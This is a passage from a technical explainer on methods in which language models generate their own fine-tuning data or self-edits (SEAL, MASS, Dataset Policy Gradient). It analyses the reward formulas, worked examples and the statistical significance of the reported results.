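    "learning_rate": 0.0001,
    "num_train_epochs": 2
  }
}
```

The first four settings switch groups of augmentations on or off. The augmentations include rotations, flips, changes of grid size, and chained or repeated transformations. The "strategy" setting determines whether the student learns to predict every token of the practice puzzles or only the output grids. The self-edit then leads to a reward as follows:

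1. A program builds practice puzzles with the two selected groups of augmentations. Suppose that it produces 200.
2. A LoRA adapter trains on these puzzles for two epochs. With two puzzles per batch, this takes 200 steps.
3. The updated model reads the original demonstrations and the test grid, and predicts the missing output.
4. If the prediction is correct, the self-edit earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
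5. ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model to write the successful self-edits.

Zweiger and colleagues sampled 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles and ran one round of ReST-EM. The whole procedure took two to three hours on one GPU.

The result of one self-edit can't show which setting was responsible, but sampling many self-edits helps. Suppose 15 are sampled for a puzzle. Six use a learning rate of 0.0001, and four of those succeed. The other nine use 0.01, and all fail. The lower rate appears in every success but in only 40% of the sample, so training the model to imitate the successes makes it more likely to choose that rate. A setting that has no effect should be about equally common among successes and failures, although with only four successes it could easily look important by chance.

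The method uses labelled demonstrations to train the student and the held-out output to compute the reward. The outer loop needs only one held-out answer for each of the 11 puzzles, far fewer answers than it needs on SQuAD. The ARC reward is also harder to earn by luck, because a grid can have up to 900 cells and a nearly correct answer counts as wrong. Once trained, the generator needs only the demonstrations from a new puzzle.

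### The step limit as part of the reward

Zweiger and colleagues discard every configuration that requires more than 375 training steps, even if it would solve the puzzle. If $n$ is the number of steps, the effective reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the updated model solves the puzzle and } n \le 375,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The limit on training steps is meant to encourage efficient adaptation and keep the experiment's computing time manageable, since one student run takes between half a minute and a few minutes. It also closes a loophole in the SQuAD experiment, where a longer list automatically gave the student more training. On ARC, the number of steps is the number of practice puzzles times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. With 250 practice puzzles and batches of two, the limit allows exactly three epochs. A generator that switches on more augmentations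 may therefore have to choose fewer epochs.

Below the limit, cost has no effect on the reward, so a solution after 370 steps earns as much as one after 40. A developer who wanted the cheapest working configuration could subtract a small charge for each step, for example

$$r = \mathrm{correct} - 0.2\,\frac{n}{375}.$$

Successful runs of 75 and 375 steps would then earn 0.96 and 0.8. ReST-EM would also have to rank the successful configurations, because imitating every configuration with a positive reward would ignore the difference in their rewards.

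### What the 72.5% measures

For the test, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. The success rate is the share of these 40 self-edits that led to a correct output.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt, no weight update | 0% |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20% (8 of 40) |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
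| Hand-tuned configuration | 100% |

Reinforcement learning adds 52.5 points. This gain is probably real, although it comes from one run of the outer loop. Even if all five self-edits for a puzzle succeeded or failed together, so that each method had only eight independent results, the gain would be about two and a half standard errors.

The 100% is less informative, because Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that this model could solve under good settings. For the same reason, the 72.5% estimates how often the generator picks a working configuration for a puzzle that has one, rather than accuracy on ARC. Many ordinary ARC puzzles would be unsolvable for a model this small under any configuration. If only one puzzle in ten were solvable, the gain of 52.5 points would shrink to about five.

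The comparison between the trained and untrained generators is fair because both faced the same eight puzzles. However, the hand-tuned configuration solves all eight, so a generator could get a perfect score by always writing that configuration, without looking at the puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues more or less expect this, since they justify the small training set by saying that one configuration worked for all tasks in the earlier research, so the model only has to learn a fixed self-edit.

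An ordinary hyperparameter search would therefore be a natural baseline. A developer could try 15 configurations on all 11 training puzzles, again using 165 student runs, and keep the configuration that solves the most puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues don't include this baseline. Their result is good evidence that the reward can steer a model towards settings that work, but little evidence that the model learns to fit the settings to each puzzle. Testing that would require puzzles that need different configurations.

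### Templates written by the model

In both SEAL experiments, a person still designs the format of the self-edit, and on SQuAD the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. Cheong and colleagues let the model design the format. Before seeing a passage, their generator, Qwen3-8B, writes a *template*, which contains an instruction for turning any passage into training text, along with six fine-tuning settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs. It then applies its own instruction to each passage, and the student trains on the result and answers SQuAD questions as before. Earlier Qwen models often failed to write usable templates.

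In each round, the model writes five templates and applies each one three times to each of 50 passages, for a total of 750 student runs. For each passage, Cheong and colleagues first drop the templates that brought no gain, then keep the two remaining templates with the highest accuracy and the best text from each. The first step avoids a weakness of SEAL's best-of-five rule, which can reward the least harmful of five bad edits. The model then trains on both writing the templates and following them.

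There are two variants. In the first, the model has no record of past templates, so it can only learn from them through its weights. In the second, an *archive* adds the two best and two worst templates so far to the prompt, with their accuracy and normalized gain:

$$g = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. Rises from 30% to 65% and from 80% to 90% both give 0.5. The archive starts with four of SEAL's prompts. The two best are instructions to rewrite the passage and to write a long list of implications, and the two worst are an instruction to repeat the passage word for word and an empty instruction.

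The table shows accuracy on 200 test passages. Most of the figures have a 95% margin of about three points.

| Round | Human "implications" prompt | Human "rewrite" prompt | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
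| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

Without the archive, the model's own templates ended up about as accurate as the implications prompt. Reinforcement learning made no visible difference to them, even on the 50 passages that supplied the rewards, where accuracy was 35.9% before training and 35.3% after four rounds. With the archive, accuracy peaked at 45.1%, far above the implications prompt and almost equal to the rewrite prompt in the same round. But the rewrite prompt worked best before any training, at 50.3%, so a developer would have done better to use it with the untrained model than to search for templates.

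### Whether the archive helped

The archive variant did better from the first round onwards, but this is weak evidence that memory helps, because the archive also contained the best human-written prompts. The model's later templates are prompts for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, which is close to a combination of the two best seed prompts. The variant without the archive did not have those prompts. Its instructions were to avoid recreating the passage and to prefer unconventional, high-risk strategies. It settled on metaphors (such as comparing photosynthesis to a factory), conditional statements and paradoxes, which are poor preparation for questions about names and dates. A third variant that always displayed the four seed prompts, without updating them, would have separated the benefit of good examples from that of a record of past attempts.

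The archive also stopped changing early. Two templates from before the first update, both with a learning rate five times SEAL's, replaced the worst entries. No later template scored low enough to replace them, and none ever replaced the best two. The comparison with the best two was uneven because their scores came from SEAL's published results, where the student also trained on the original passage. The ordinary implications prompt did far worse in the new setup than in SEAL's, so the long list's recorded 49.3% may have been too high a score to compare new templates against. Like any store of old self-edits, an archive holds rewards that go stale as the model changes, and avoiding this would mean measuring the entries again on the current model.

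Two of the larger changes in the archive column may have little to do with learning. On the test passages, each figure for the model's own templates comes from a single template, and the three-point margin doesn't include chance variation in which template the model wrote. The 4.4% came from an instruction to write hypothetical scenarios and alternative explanations, with 15 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0015. Cheong and colleagues blame the learning rate, but the instruction could also be a cause, since hypothetical scenarios may omit or contradict the facts in the passage.

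They attribute the decline after round 2 to repeated training on an ever narrower set of self-edits. However, the templates that scored 45.1% and 36.5% contain identical instructions. They differ only in that the later one updates the weights after every training sequence instead of every two, which doubles the number of updates. Either that change or damage to the model could explain the decline. On the training passages, the score fell less over the same rounds, from 40.1% to 36.3%, with margins of error of about four points.

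### How the templates became alike

Cheong and colleagues measured variety by converting each instruction into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. For two instructions with unit vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$, the similarity is

$$s(i,j) = \frac{1 + e_i^{\top} e_j}{2},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They averaged this over the ten possible pairs among a round's five templates, and computed a similar score for the fine-tuning settings.

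| Variant | Instructions, start | Instructions, end | Settings, start | Settings, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| With archive | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

By the end, the five templates in the archive variant had identical settings and nearly identical instructions, partly because the prompt recommended staying close to the settings of the best templates. But variety also fell without the archive, and the way Cheong and colleagues build the training set makes this almost unavoidable. They keep two templates for each of 50 passages, which gives up to 100 examples of template writing, but each round has only five different templates. Each template therefore appears about 20 times on average, always as the answer to the same prompt. If one template is slightly better than the others on most passages, it can make up as much as half of the examples,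 and the next round's five templates will resemble it.

Keeping two winners instead of one was meant to prevent this, but it wasn't enough. Cheong and colleagues suggest explicitly encouraging novelty, for example by keeping an archive of the best template of each kind. Some problem generators use a diversity reward for the same purpose. Either method would have to be balanced against accuracy, because new templates are easy to write and most are worse than the rewrite prompt.

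### Narrow and open spaces of edits

ReST-EM can only reinforce edits that the model already samples. If each sample succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. On ARC, the untrained generator succeeded 20% of the time on the test puzzles. At that rate, 15 attempts at a training puzzle would include at least one success 96% of the time. The model chooses from only 32 combinations of augmentations and loss, plus a learning rate and a number of epochs, so a few hundred attempts can cover much of the menu.

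The template search had far more possibilities to explore but made fewer attempts, with only 25 training templates in each variant over the whole experiment. If one template in a hundred beat the rewrite prompt, 25 independent attempts would find one only 22% of the time, and the later templates were close to copies. Most of the computation went into measuring each template precisely, with 150 student runs per template. Testing 50 templates on five passages each, then retesting the best few on more passages, would explore more with similar computation. The first scores would be noisy, but templates can differ widely. The human prompts alone ranged from 20% to 50%.

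A generator restricted to a narrow menu can't find anything the designers left out. SEAL's generator, for example, can't invent a new kind of practice puzzle for ARC, and the best result in that experiment still came from settings that people had tuned by hand. Allowing open-ended edits removes this limit but admits many more useless or harmful ones. *Self-WSP* (2026) has a language model propose direct changes to its own weights and keeps those that improve its results on practice questions. Most proposals failed, often because they repeated an earlier edit or made a change that the prompt had forbidden, and the procedure kept only 12% of the valid ones. In one version of the experiment, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions. One edit, however, raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 78 on one practice batch and from 20 to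 87 on another. The model's explanation of that edit contradicted what the edit did, so the improvement was probably luck.

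## Practice problems rewarded by their effect on one test problem

On ARC, SEAL gave one reward to a whole configuration, so a single run couldn't show which setting had helped. In March 2026, Kaya and Rui published MASS, a framework that computes a separate reward for each piece of training data. Its downstream task is a single mathematics problem, for which the model writes practice problems, each with a worked solution. A scorer weights each practice problem, and the model trains briefly on the weighted set before attempting the original problem.

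Suppose the original problem asks how many committees of five, chosen from six women and four men, include at least two women. The model might write a practice problem about choosing a football team, one about drawing cards and one about simplifying factorials. The football problem probably helps most, so the scorer should learn to give it the most weight.

This method is test-time training, as in the ARC experiment, except that the model writes the practice problems itself. The outer loop trains the generator to write practice problems, the scorer to weight them and the model to solve the original problem. The reward for all three is how well the model does on the original problem after its update.

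### Deriving the reward for one example

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the student's loss on practice example $i$, $w_i$ the weight of that example, and $\eta$ the step size. One step of the inner loop is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Let $L(\theta')$ be the updated student's loss on the original problem. If a little more weight on example $i$ lowers this loss, the example was useful. The reward is therefore the negative derivative of the final loss with respect to the weight:

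$$r_i = -\frac{\partial L(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla L(\theta')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial w_i} = \eta\,\nabla L(\theta')^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The middle expression comes from the chain rule, and the last one follows because $\partial\theta'/\partial w_i = -\eta\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$. The result is a dot product of two gradients, which is positive when training on the example moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on the original problem. It grows with the length of the example's gradient, so an example that moves the student further gets a larger reward.

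The gradient of $L$ is taken at $\theta'$, the student's parameters after the update. The other examples in the set help determine $\theta'$, so an example's reward depends on them too.

Backpropagation gives the derivatives for all the examples in one pass, without leaving each one out in turn. The derivative doesn't show which word to change, so the generator receives $r_i$ as an ordinary policy-gradient reward for text $i$. The scorer can learn directly from the derivative because its output is continuous.

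The scorer and its training method come from *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind system for filtering pretraining text. MASS takes two inner steps, which makes the calculation harder. A change in the first step also changes the gradients in the second, so the derivative involves second derivatives of the loss. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight steps and found that two worked about as well as more. But they trained models from scratch on web text, so the finding may not hold for a dozen practice problems.

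### A student with one parameter

A student has a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0 and should reach 2. Its final loss is $L = \tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. Three practice examples have losses $\tfrac12(\theta-a_i)^2$, which pull $\theta$ towards $a_1 = 3$, $a_2 = -1$ and $a_3 = 10$. All three have weight 1, and the step size is 0.1.

At 0, the gradient of each practice loss is $-a_i$. The three pulls sum to 12, so one step takes the parameter from 0 to 1.2 and the final loss falls from 2 to 0.32. At 1.2 the gradient of the final loss is $1.2 - 2 = -0.8$. Each reward is therefore

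$$r_i = 0.1 \times (-0.8)\times(-a_i) = 0.08\,a_i.$$

| Example pulls towards | Reward with step size 0.1 | Increase in final loss if left out | Reward with step size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.285 | −0.24 |
| −1 | −0.08 | −0.075 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.300 | −0.80 |

The example at 10 is furthest from the truth but gets the largest reward, because it moves the student furthest in a useful direction. The example at 3 is nearly right and gets less than a third as much. An example at exactly 2, added with a tiny weight, would get only 0.16. Leaving out each example in turn gives the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't depend on using derivatives.

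With a larger step size of 0.2, the same three examples overshoot and take the parameter to 2.4. The student now needs to move back, so every reward changes sign and only the example at −1 has a positive reward. With a step size of one sixth, the student lands exactly on 2 and every reward is zero, even though the set as a whole could not have done better. The reward measures the value of slightly increasing an example's weight while the rest of the set stays fixed, not the value of the whole set.

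Taking more steps has a similar effect. A second step of 0.1 would move the parameter from 1.2 to 2.04, slightly past the target, and all three rewards would again change sign. The example at 10 is useful only because training stops early. If training continued until the parameter stopped moving, it would settle at 4, the average of the three examples, which is as far from 2 as it was at the start.

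The scorer can strengthen the preference for extreme examples. Calian and colleagues pass the scores through a softmax, a function that makes all the weights positive and sum to 1. Raising one example's weight then lowers the others', and the derivative of the final loss with respect to a score $s_i$ becomes

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big).$$

The expression is now positive only for examples that help more than the weighted average. With weights of one third and a step size of 0.3, the student again moves to 1.2, and the expression gives −0.08, −0.40 and 0.48. A scorer of this kind would shift weight away from the example at 3, even though it helps, and towards the example at 10, which helps more.

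### Whether rewarded solutions have to be correct

The formula has no term for whether a practice solution is correct. A solution to the football problem might set up the count properly but then multiply 7 by 8 and get 54. Most of its tokens still show the right method, so its gradient probably points in a useful direction. This is consistent with Sundaram and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their most useful questions had fully correct solutions.

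However, the reward does not favour errors in general. When Calian and colleagues replaced varying shares of the tokens in their training text with random ones, their scorer learned to give the more corrupted sequences lower weights. Random tokens move the student in no consistent direction, whereas the example at 10 is wrong but moves it the right way. Calian and colleagues also measured the final loss on a broad sample of held-out text, where an error that helps with one passage will usually hurt on another.

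MASS computes each reward from a single problem, so an error can more easily raise the reward by luck. But the generator learns from many problems, and an error that helps on one by luck won't help on the next. The errors most likely to persist are systematic ones, such as exaggerating a method that the student uses too rarely. The reward will probably leave mistakes uncorrected more than it encourages them. Anyone reusing the practice problems, for instance to train another model for longer, would have to check the solutions first.

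Another risk is that the generator copies the test problem by restating it with new names and solving it. The reward doesn't prevent this, and it should be high when the solution is right. The update would then mostly make the model more confident in an answer it could already produce. If the solution is wrong, the update would reinforce the mistake.

### The experiment and its sampling error

Kaya and Rui used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,000 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. For each problem, the model wrote 12 candidate practice examples, and the student took two inner steps. They tested on MATH-500, which contains 500 other problems from the same collection.

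| Method | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 43.6% |
| Test-time update on practice problems from the untrained generator | 46.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.1% |
| MASS, trained with full reference solutions | 54.1% |
| MASS, trained with a verifier | 59.0% |

With 500 problems, the best score has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points, by the formula used for the SQuAD scores, which Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The difference between two independent scores would have a margin of about 6.2 points, but the true margin is smaller because all these methods faced the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, for many tests, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score, which gives a margin of about 4.4 points here.

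The verifier version beats GRPO by 9.9 points, well outside both margins. Untrained practice beats the base model by 3.0 points (15 problems), which is within both. GRPO beats the base model by 5.5 points, MASS with reference solutions beats GRPO by 5.0, and the verifier version beats the reference version by 4.9. These three differences are significant under Wang's rule but would not be if the scores were independent.

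The figures are probably a little more precise than this. A score of 49.1% would mean 245.5 correct answers out of 500, and 54.1% would mean 270.5, so at least these two scores must be averages over several attempts or runs. Wang found that on MATH-500, the noise from sampling a model's answers is typically more than twice the noise from the choice of problems. Averaging reduces only the sampling noise, and two attempts per problem would reduce the margin from 4.4 points to about 3.4. None of these margins accounts for the possibility that another run of the outer loop might have produced a better or worse generator.

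The base score also depends heavily on the prompt, the length limit and the grading. For the same model on MATH-500, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 32.5% and *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.6%. The difference is about as large as MASS's whole gain of 15.4 points, so only scores from the same set-up are comparable. Gains are somewhat more comparable across set-ups. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards gained 6.1 points in *Mirage or Method?* with a different training set, close to the 5.5 points Kaya and Rui got from GRPO, so their baseline doesn't look unusually weak.

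Llama is also a sensible model for this experiment. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points, which makes it hard to attribute a gain on that model to any particular reward. The same rewards lowered Llama's score by 5.7 points.

### Worked solutions, final answers and no labels

MASS needs labels only during outer-loop training. At test time, the model writes practice problems and trains on them without knowing the answer to the original problem. In the outer loop, the two versions of MASS use different kinds of label to compute the final loss $L$.

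A worked solution gives the simplest loss. It is the negative log-probability that the updated student assigns to the reference text $y^*$ for problem $x$:

$$L(\theta') = -\log p_{\theta'}(y^*\mid x).$$

This reward is differentiable, requires no sampling, and provides a signal even on problems the student never solves. But it rewards predicting one person's wording. Suppose a reference solution has 200 tokens, and the last three state the answer. Raising the probability of each of the other 197 tokens from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the loss by about 18.8 in total. Raising the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 2.2. Practice problems that imitate the style of the reference solutions could therefore earn a higher reward than ones that help the student find the answer.

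A final answer is a smaller label, but it is enough for a verifier to check the student's own attempts. The verifier's yes-or-no result has no useful derivative, so the usual substitute is a policy-gradient loss. The updated student makes $K$ attempts $y_1,\dots,y_K$, the verifier marks them, and each gets an advantage $\hat A_k$, as in GRPO. With the attempts and advantages held fixed, the loss

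$$L(\theta') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat A_k\,\log p_{\theta'}(y_k\mid x)$$

is differentiable. A practice example then earns a reward if more weight on it would make the correct attempts more probable relative to the incorrect ones. The student can solve the problem in its own style, which may explain why the version with less information per label scored 4.9 points higher. That lead is close to the margin of error, though, and the two versions may differ in other ways that affect the score.

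Using a verifier takes more compute than using a reference solution, because the student has to write several full attempts after its update for every training problem, whereas a reference solution takes a single pass to score. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the advantages are zero and the practice problems get no reward. This shouldn't happen too often with a base model that already solves over 40% of such problems, but on much harder problems a worked solution might be the only usable label.

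Some methods use no labels. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 answers to each test question, treat the most common one as correct and train the model with GRPO to produce it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, a gain of 15.1 points, nearly as large as MASS's. The tests differ, however, because this model trains on all 500 test questions together, for ten passes, before answering them. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model on new variants of the unlabelled test questions, which makes the method more like MASS.

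Majority answers work as labels only where the majority is usually right. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Llama, training on majority-vote labels raised the MATH-500 score by 5.2 points, compared with 6.1 for correct labels. On a set of logic puzzles that the model almost never solved, the gains were 0.7 points with majority-vote labels and 20.2 with correct ones. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can make a model worse at some problems by repeatedly reinforcing a wrong majority answer.

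### How much of the gain comes from the practice

The outer loop also trains the model to solve problems, so the 59.0% combines a better solver with the effect of the practice. Running the trained model on MATH-500 with the test-time update switched off would separate the two. This would take only one more evaluation, but the results table doesn't include it. If the trained model scored 49% without its update, the practice would add ten points, whereas a score of 57% would mean that it added only two and that MASS was mainly a good way to train a solver.

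Ordinary GRPO is the closest available substitute for the missing row. Subtracting its score gives 9.9 points, but this equals the effect of the practice only if MASS's solver training is exactly as good as GRPO, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The only direct measurement of practice at test time is the untrained generator's gain of 3.0 points, which could be chance. The trained generator presumably writes better problems, but how much better is unknown.

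Even the missing row might be hard to interpret. The outer loop rewards the model for its performance after an update, so the model could come to depend on being updated and do badly otherwise. A low score without the update would then make the practice look more valuable than it is. A developer could check for this by updating the trained model on practice written for a different problem. If that worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from updating on mathematics in general, and there would be no need to write practice for each problem.

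MASS also uses much more computation per test problem than answering once, and there are simpler ways to use that computation. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) tested majority voting, without any training, on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. On MATH-500, the model scored 52.8% with one attempt, 58.2% with a vote among four and 67.3% with a vote among 16. Their base score is higher than Kaya and Rui's, perhaps partly because they used a language model as the grader, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. Voting among 16 attempts raised the score by 14.5 points, almost as much as MASS's 15.4-point gain over its base model.

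Writing 12 practice problems with solutions probably takes about as many tokens as 12 attempts at the original, and MASS then adds two training steps and a final attempt. On these figures, a user with unlabelled problems and no time to train anything would do about as well by voting. A user could also combine the two methods by voting after the update. MASS with 16 votes should beat GRPO with 16 votes by a clear margin if practice teaches the student something new, but voting should remove most of MASS's lead if the update mostly makes the model more confident in answers it already favoured.

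## A separate reward for each synthetic text

MASS uses a derivative to give each of a dozen practice problems its own reward. Thrush and colleagues at Stanford use the same kind of derivative in their Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), with training runs on as many as 98,304 texts. They wanted to know how precisely synthetic text can control the model that trains on it, so they chose odd goals, such as drawing a QR code in the model's weights.

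### The noise in a single score

*Learning To Simulate* (2018) rewarded whole datasets. A policy chose the settings of a simulator, which produced a labelled training set. The researchers trained a model on that set until it converged, then used the model's accuracy on validation data as the policy's reward. The policy only had to choose simulator settings, whereas a language model that writes 1,024 texts makes tens of thousands of word choices, and a single score doesn't show which of them helped.

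Suppose each text moves the student's score up or down by about one point, independently of the others. The other 1,023 texts together move it by about $\sqrt{1023} \approx 32$ points, so the noise is about 32 times as large as the effect of any one text. Averaging over datasets reduces the noise, but making it as small as the effect takes about 1,000 datasets, each with its own student run. This rough figure fits Thrush and colleagues' estimate of thousands of times the usual compute.

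### From sampled texts to a generator update

The generator in all the DPG experiments starts as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its prompt contains a Wikipedia article and asks it to rephrase the article while keeping all of the content. The student is either another copy of the same model or GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. With the numbers from the QR code experiment, one step of the outer loop works like this:

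1. The generator reads 24,576 articles and writes four rephrasings of each, up to 128 tokens long. That makes 98,304 texts.
2. A program multiplies the student's loss on each text $i$ by a weight $w_i = 1$. This changes nothing in the training, but it gives the program a quantity to differentiate with respect to.
3. A fresh GPT-2 trains on the texts in 96 steps, with 1,024 texts per step.
4. The program computes the metric $\Phi$ on the trained student. Higher is better, so for a loss $\Phi$ is the negative of the loss.
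5. It then works backwards through all 96 training steps to find how $\Phi$ would change if each weight were slightly larger.
6. That derivative, the metagradient, is the reward for text $i$:

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(\theta'(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

7. GRPO compares the four rephrasings of each article and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.
8. The program discards the student and returns to step 1 with the updated generator.

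One student run and one backward pass therefore produce 98,304 separate rewards, whereas SEAL needed 15 student runs for every self-edit it reinforced. But because the backward pass through training takes a lot of compute, Thrush and colleagues could use several inner steps only with GPT-2 and limited the larger student to one.

Comparing four rephrasings of the same article also holds the subject constant, so differences in their rewards come mostly from how the generator wrote them.

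The comparison also has GRPO's drawback of scaling small differences up to full size. Suppose that the four rephrasings of one article have metagradients of 0.003, 0.001, −0.001 and −0.003. Their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the metagradients for another article are a hundred times smaller, the advantages are exactly the same, even if these tiny differences are mostly noise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, reward each generated question separately and had to deal with this problem. They add the average standard deviation of the whole batch, $\bar\sigma$, to the denominator:

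$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \bar\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With just these two articles in the batch, the highest advantage would be about 0.89 for the first article and 0.03 for the second.

### What the theorem covers

A metagradient measures the effect of giving more weight to a text that already exists, but after an update, the generator writes new texts. Thrush and colleagues prove a theorem about when reweighting existing texts is nearly equivalent to generating new ones.

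The true objective is the two-level one, with $\Phi$ as the score: $F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\phi}[\Phi(\theta'(D))]$.

Suppose that the current generator, with weights $\phi_0$, has already written the texts. To estimate what a slightly different generator $\phi$ would achieve, one can keep these texts and weight each by how much more likely the new generator is to write it, $w_i = \pi_\phi(x_i)/\pi_{\phi_0}(x_i)$. A text that has become twice as likely counts double. This gives a substitute objective:

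$$F'(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_{\phi_0}}\big[\Phi(\theta'(w(\phi), D))\big].$$

At $\phi = \phi_0$ every weight is 1, and the derivative of $w_i$ is $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x_i)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla F'(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(x_i)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient, with the metagradient as the reward for each text. So DPG follows the gradient of $F'$ exactly, on average. The theorem bounds the distance between this gradient and the true one for a student that takes $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$:

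$$\sup_{\phi_0}\big\|\nabla F(\phi_0) - \nabla F'(\phi_0)\big\| = O\big(\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}\big).$$

The approximation is good if the batches are large and the learning rate is small relative to the number of steps. The two gradients differ because doubling the weight of one text pulls the student twice in the same direction, whereas two separately written texts would pull in slightly different directions. The average pull is the same in both cases, but the scatter around it differs, and large batches and a small learning rate reduce the effect of that scatter.

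The proof assumes that the generator's log-probabilities and the expected metric vary smoothly with the generator's weights. It also assumes that the metric is bounded and doesn't change abruptly when the student's weights change slightly. The student's loss must be smooth and convex, with bounded gradients and at least some gradient noise in every direction. A convex loss has no local minimum other than the global one, and language models' losses are not convex. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work for GPT-2.

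The bound is given in $O$ notation, which omits the constants, so one can't use it to calculate the error for a particular run. It also concerns the average gradient rather than the number of texts needed to estimate that gradient well. The theorem covers a plain policy gradient and an SGD student, while the experiments used GRPO and worked well only when the student trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

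### Images written into GPT-2's weights

The QR code is a 21-by-21 grid of 441 squares. Each square corresponds to one weight in a corner of GPT-2's output matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The square is one colour if training raises the weight and the other if training lowers it.

To turn this into a metric, let $Y$ be the target pattern, with entries of 1 and −1, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the corner of the matrix before and after training. The loss is

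$$\mathrm{mean}\Big(\ln\big(1 + e^{-20\,Y\odot(P_1 - P_0)}\big)\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The loss falls when each weight moves in the direction that the pattern requires.

After 200 outer-loop steps, or about 19.7 million rephrasings, GPT-2 trained on the generator's texts had a scannable QR code in its weights. Finding the code requires both the original and the trained weights, because 96 steps of Adam at this learning rate change a weight by at most about 0.0005. The pattern appears only after subtracting the original weights from the trained ones and keeping the sign of each difference.

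Thrush and colleagues ran the experiment only once because they had limited compute. They used the same articles in every step and did not test the generator on new ones. QR codes include error correction, so a code can be readable even if some of its 441 squares are wrong.

They studied the method more closely with a smaller picture, the number 67 drawn in 6 by 7 squares. They varied the number of inner steps behind each reward and kept the total number of texts the same:

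| Inner steps per reward | Texts per generator update | Generator updates | Total texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 3,840 | 3.9 million |
| 8 | 8,192 | 480 | 3.9 million |
| 96 | 98,304 | 40 | 3.9 million |

Every test used new articles and 96 steps of student training. Only the generator rewarded through 96 steps of Adam got all 42 squares of the picture right. It came close on its first run and succeeded on a second run with a different sample of articles. More inner steps were associated with more stable results, but only weakly with more correct squares.

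The generator with one-step rewards did worse, even though it had 96 times as many updates. A one-step reward estimates the effect of a text on a student that trains for one step, but the test used students that had trained for 96. So the result does not contradict the theorem, whose error term $\sqrt{\eta T}$ grows with the number of steps. The one-step estimate may be accurate, but it does not measure a text's effect over 96 steps.

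A third goal was to reduce the $\ell^2$ norm of GPT-2's output matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Again, only Adam made reasonable progress, and the one-step version stopped improving early. The norm fell only slightly because 96 small steps can't move the weights far.

Thrush and colleagues also tried using $\Phi$ itself as a shared reward for all the texts in a dataset. They split each batch into four datasets and trained a student on each, so the generator received only four different scores per update, however many texts it wrote. This baseline failed at every task. The comparison shows that separate rewards are far more efficient for a given number of texts. A shared reward might still work with thousands more student runs, which the baseline lacked and which the noise calculation suggests are necessary.

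### Why the optimizer matters

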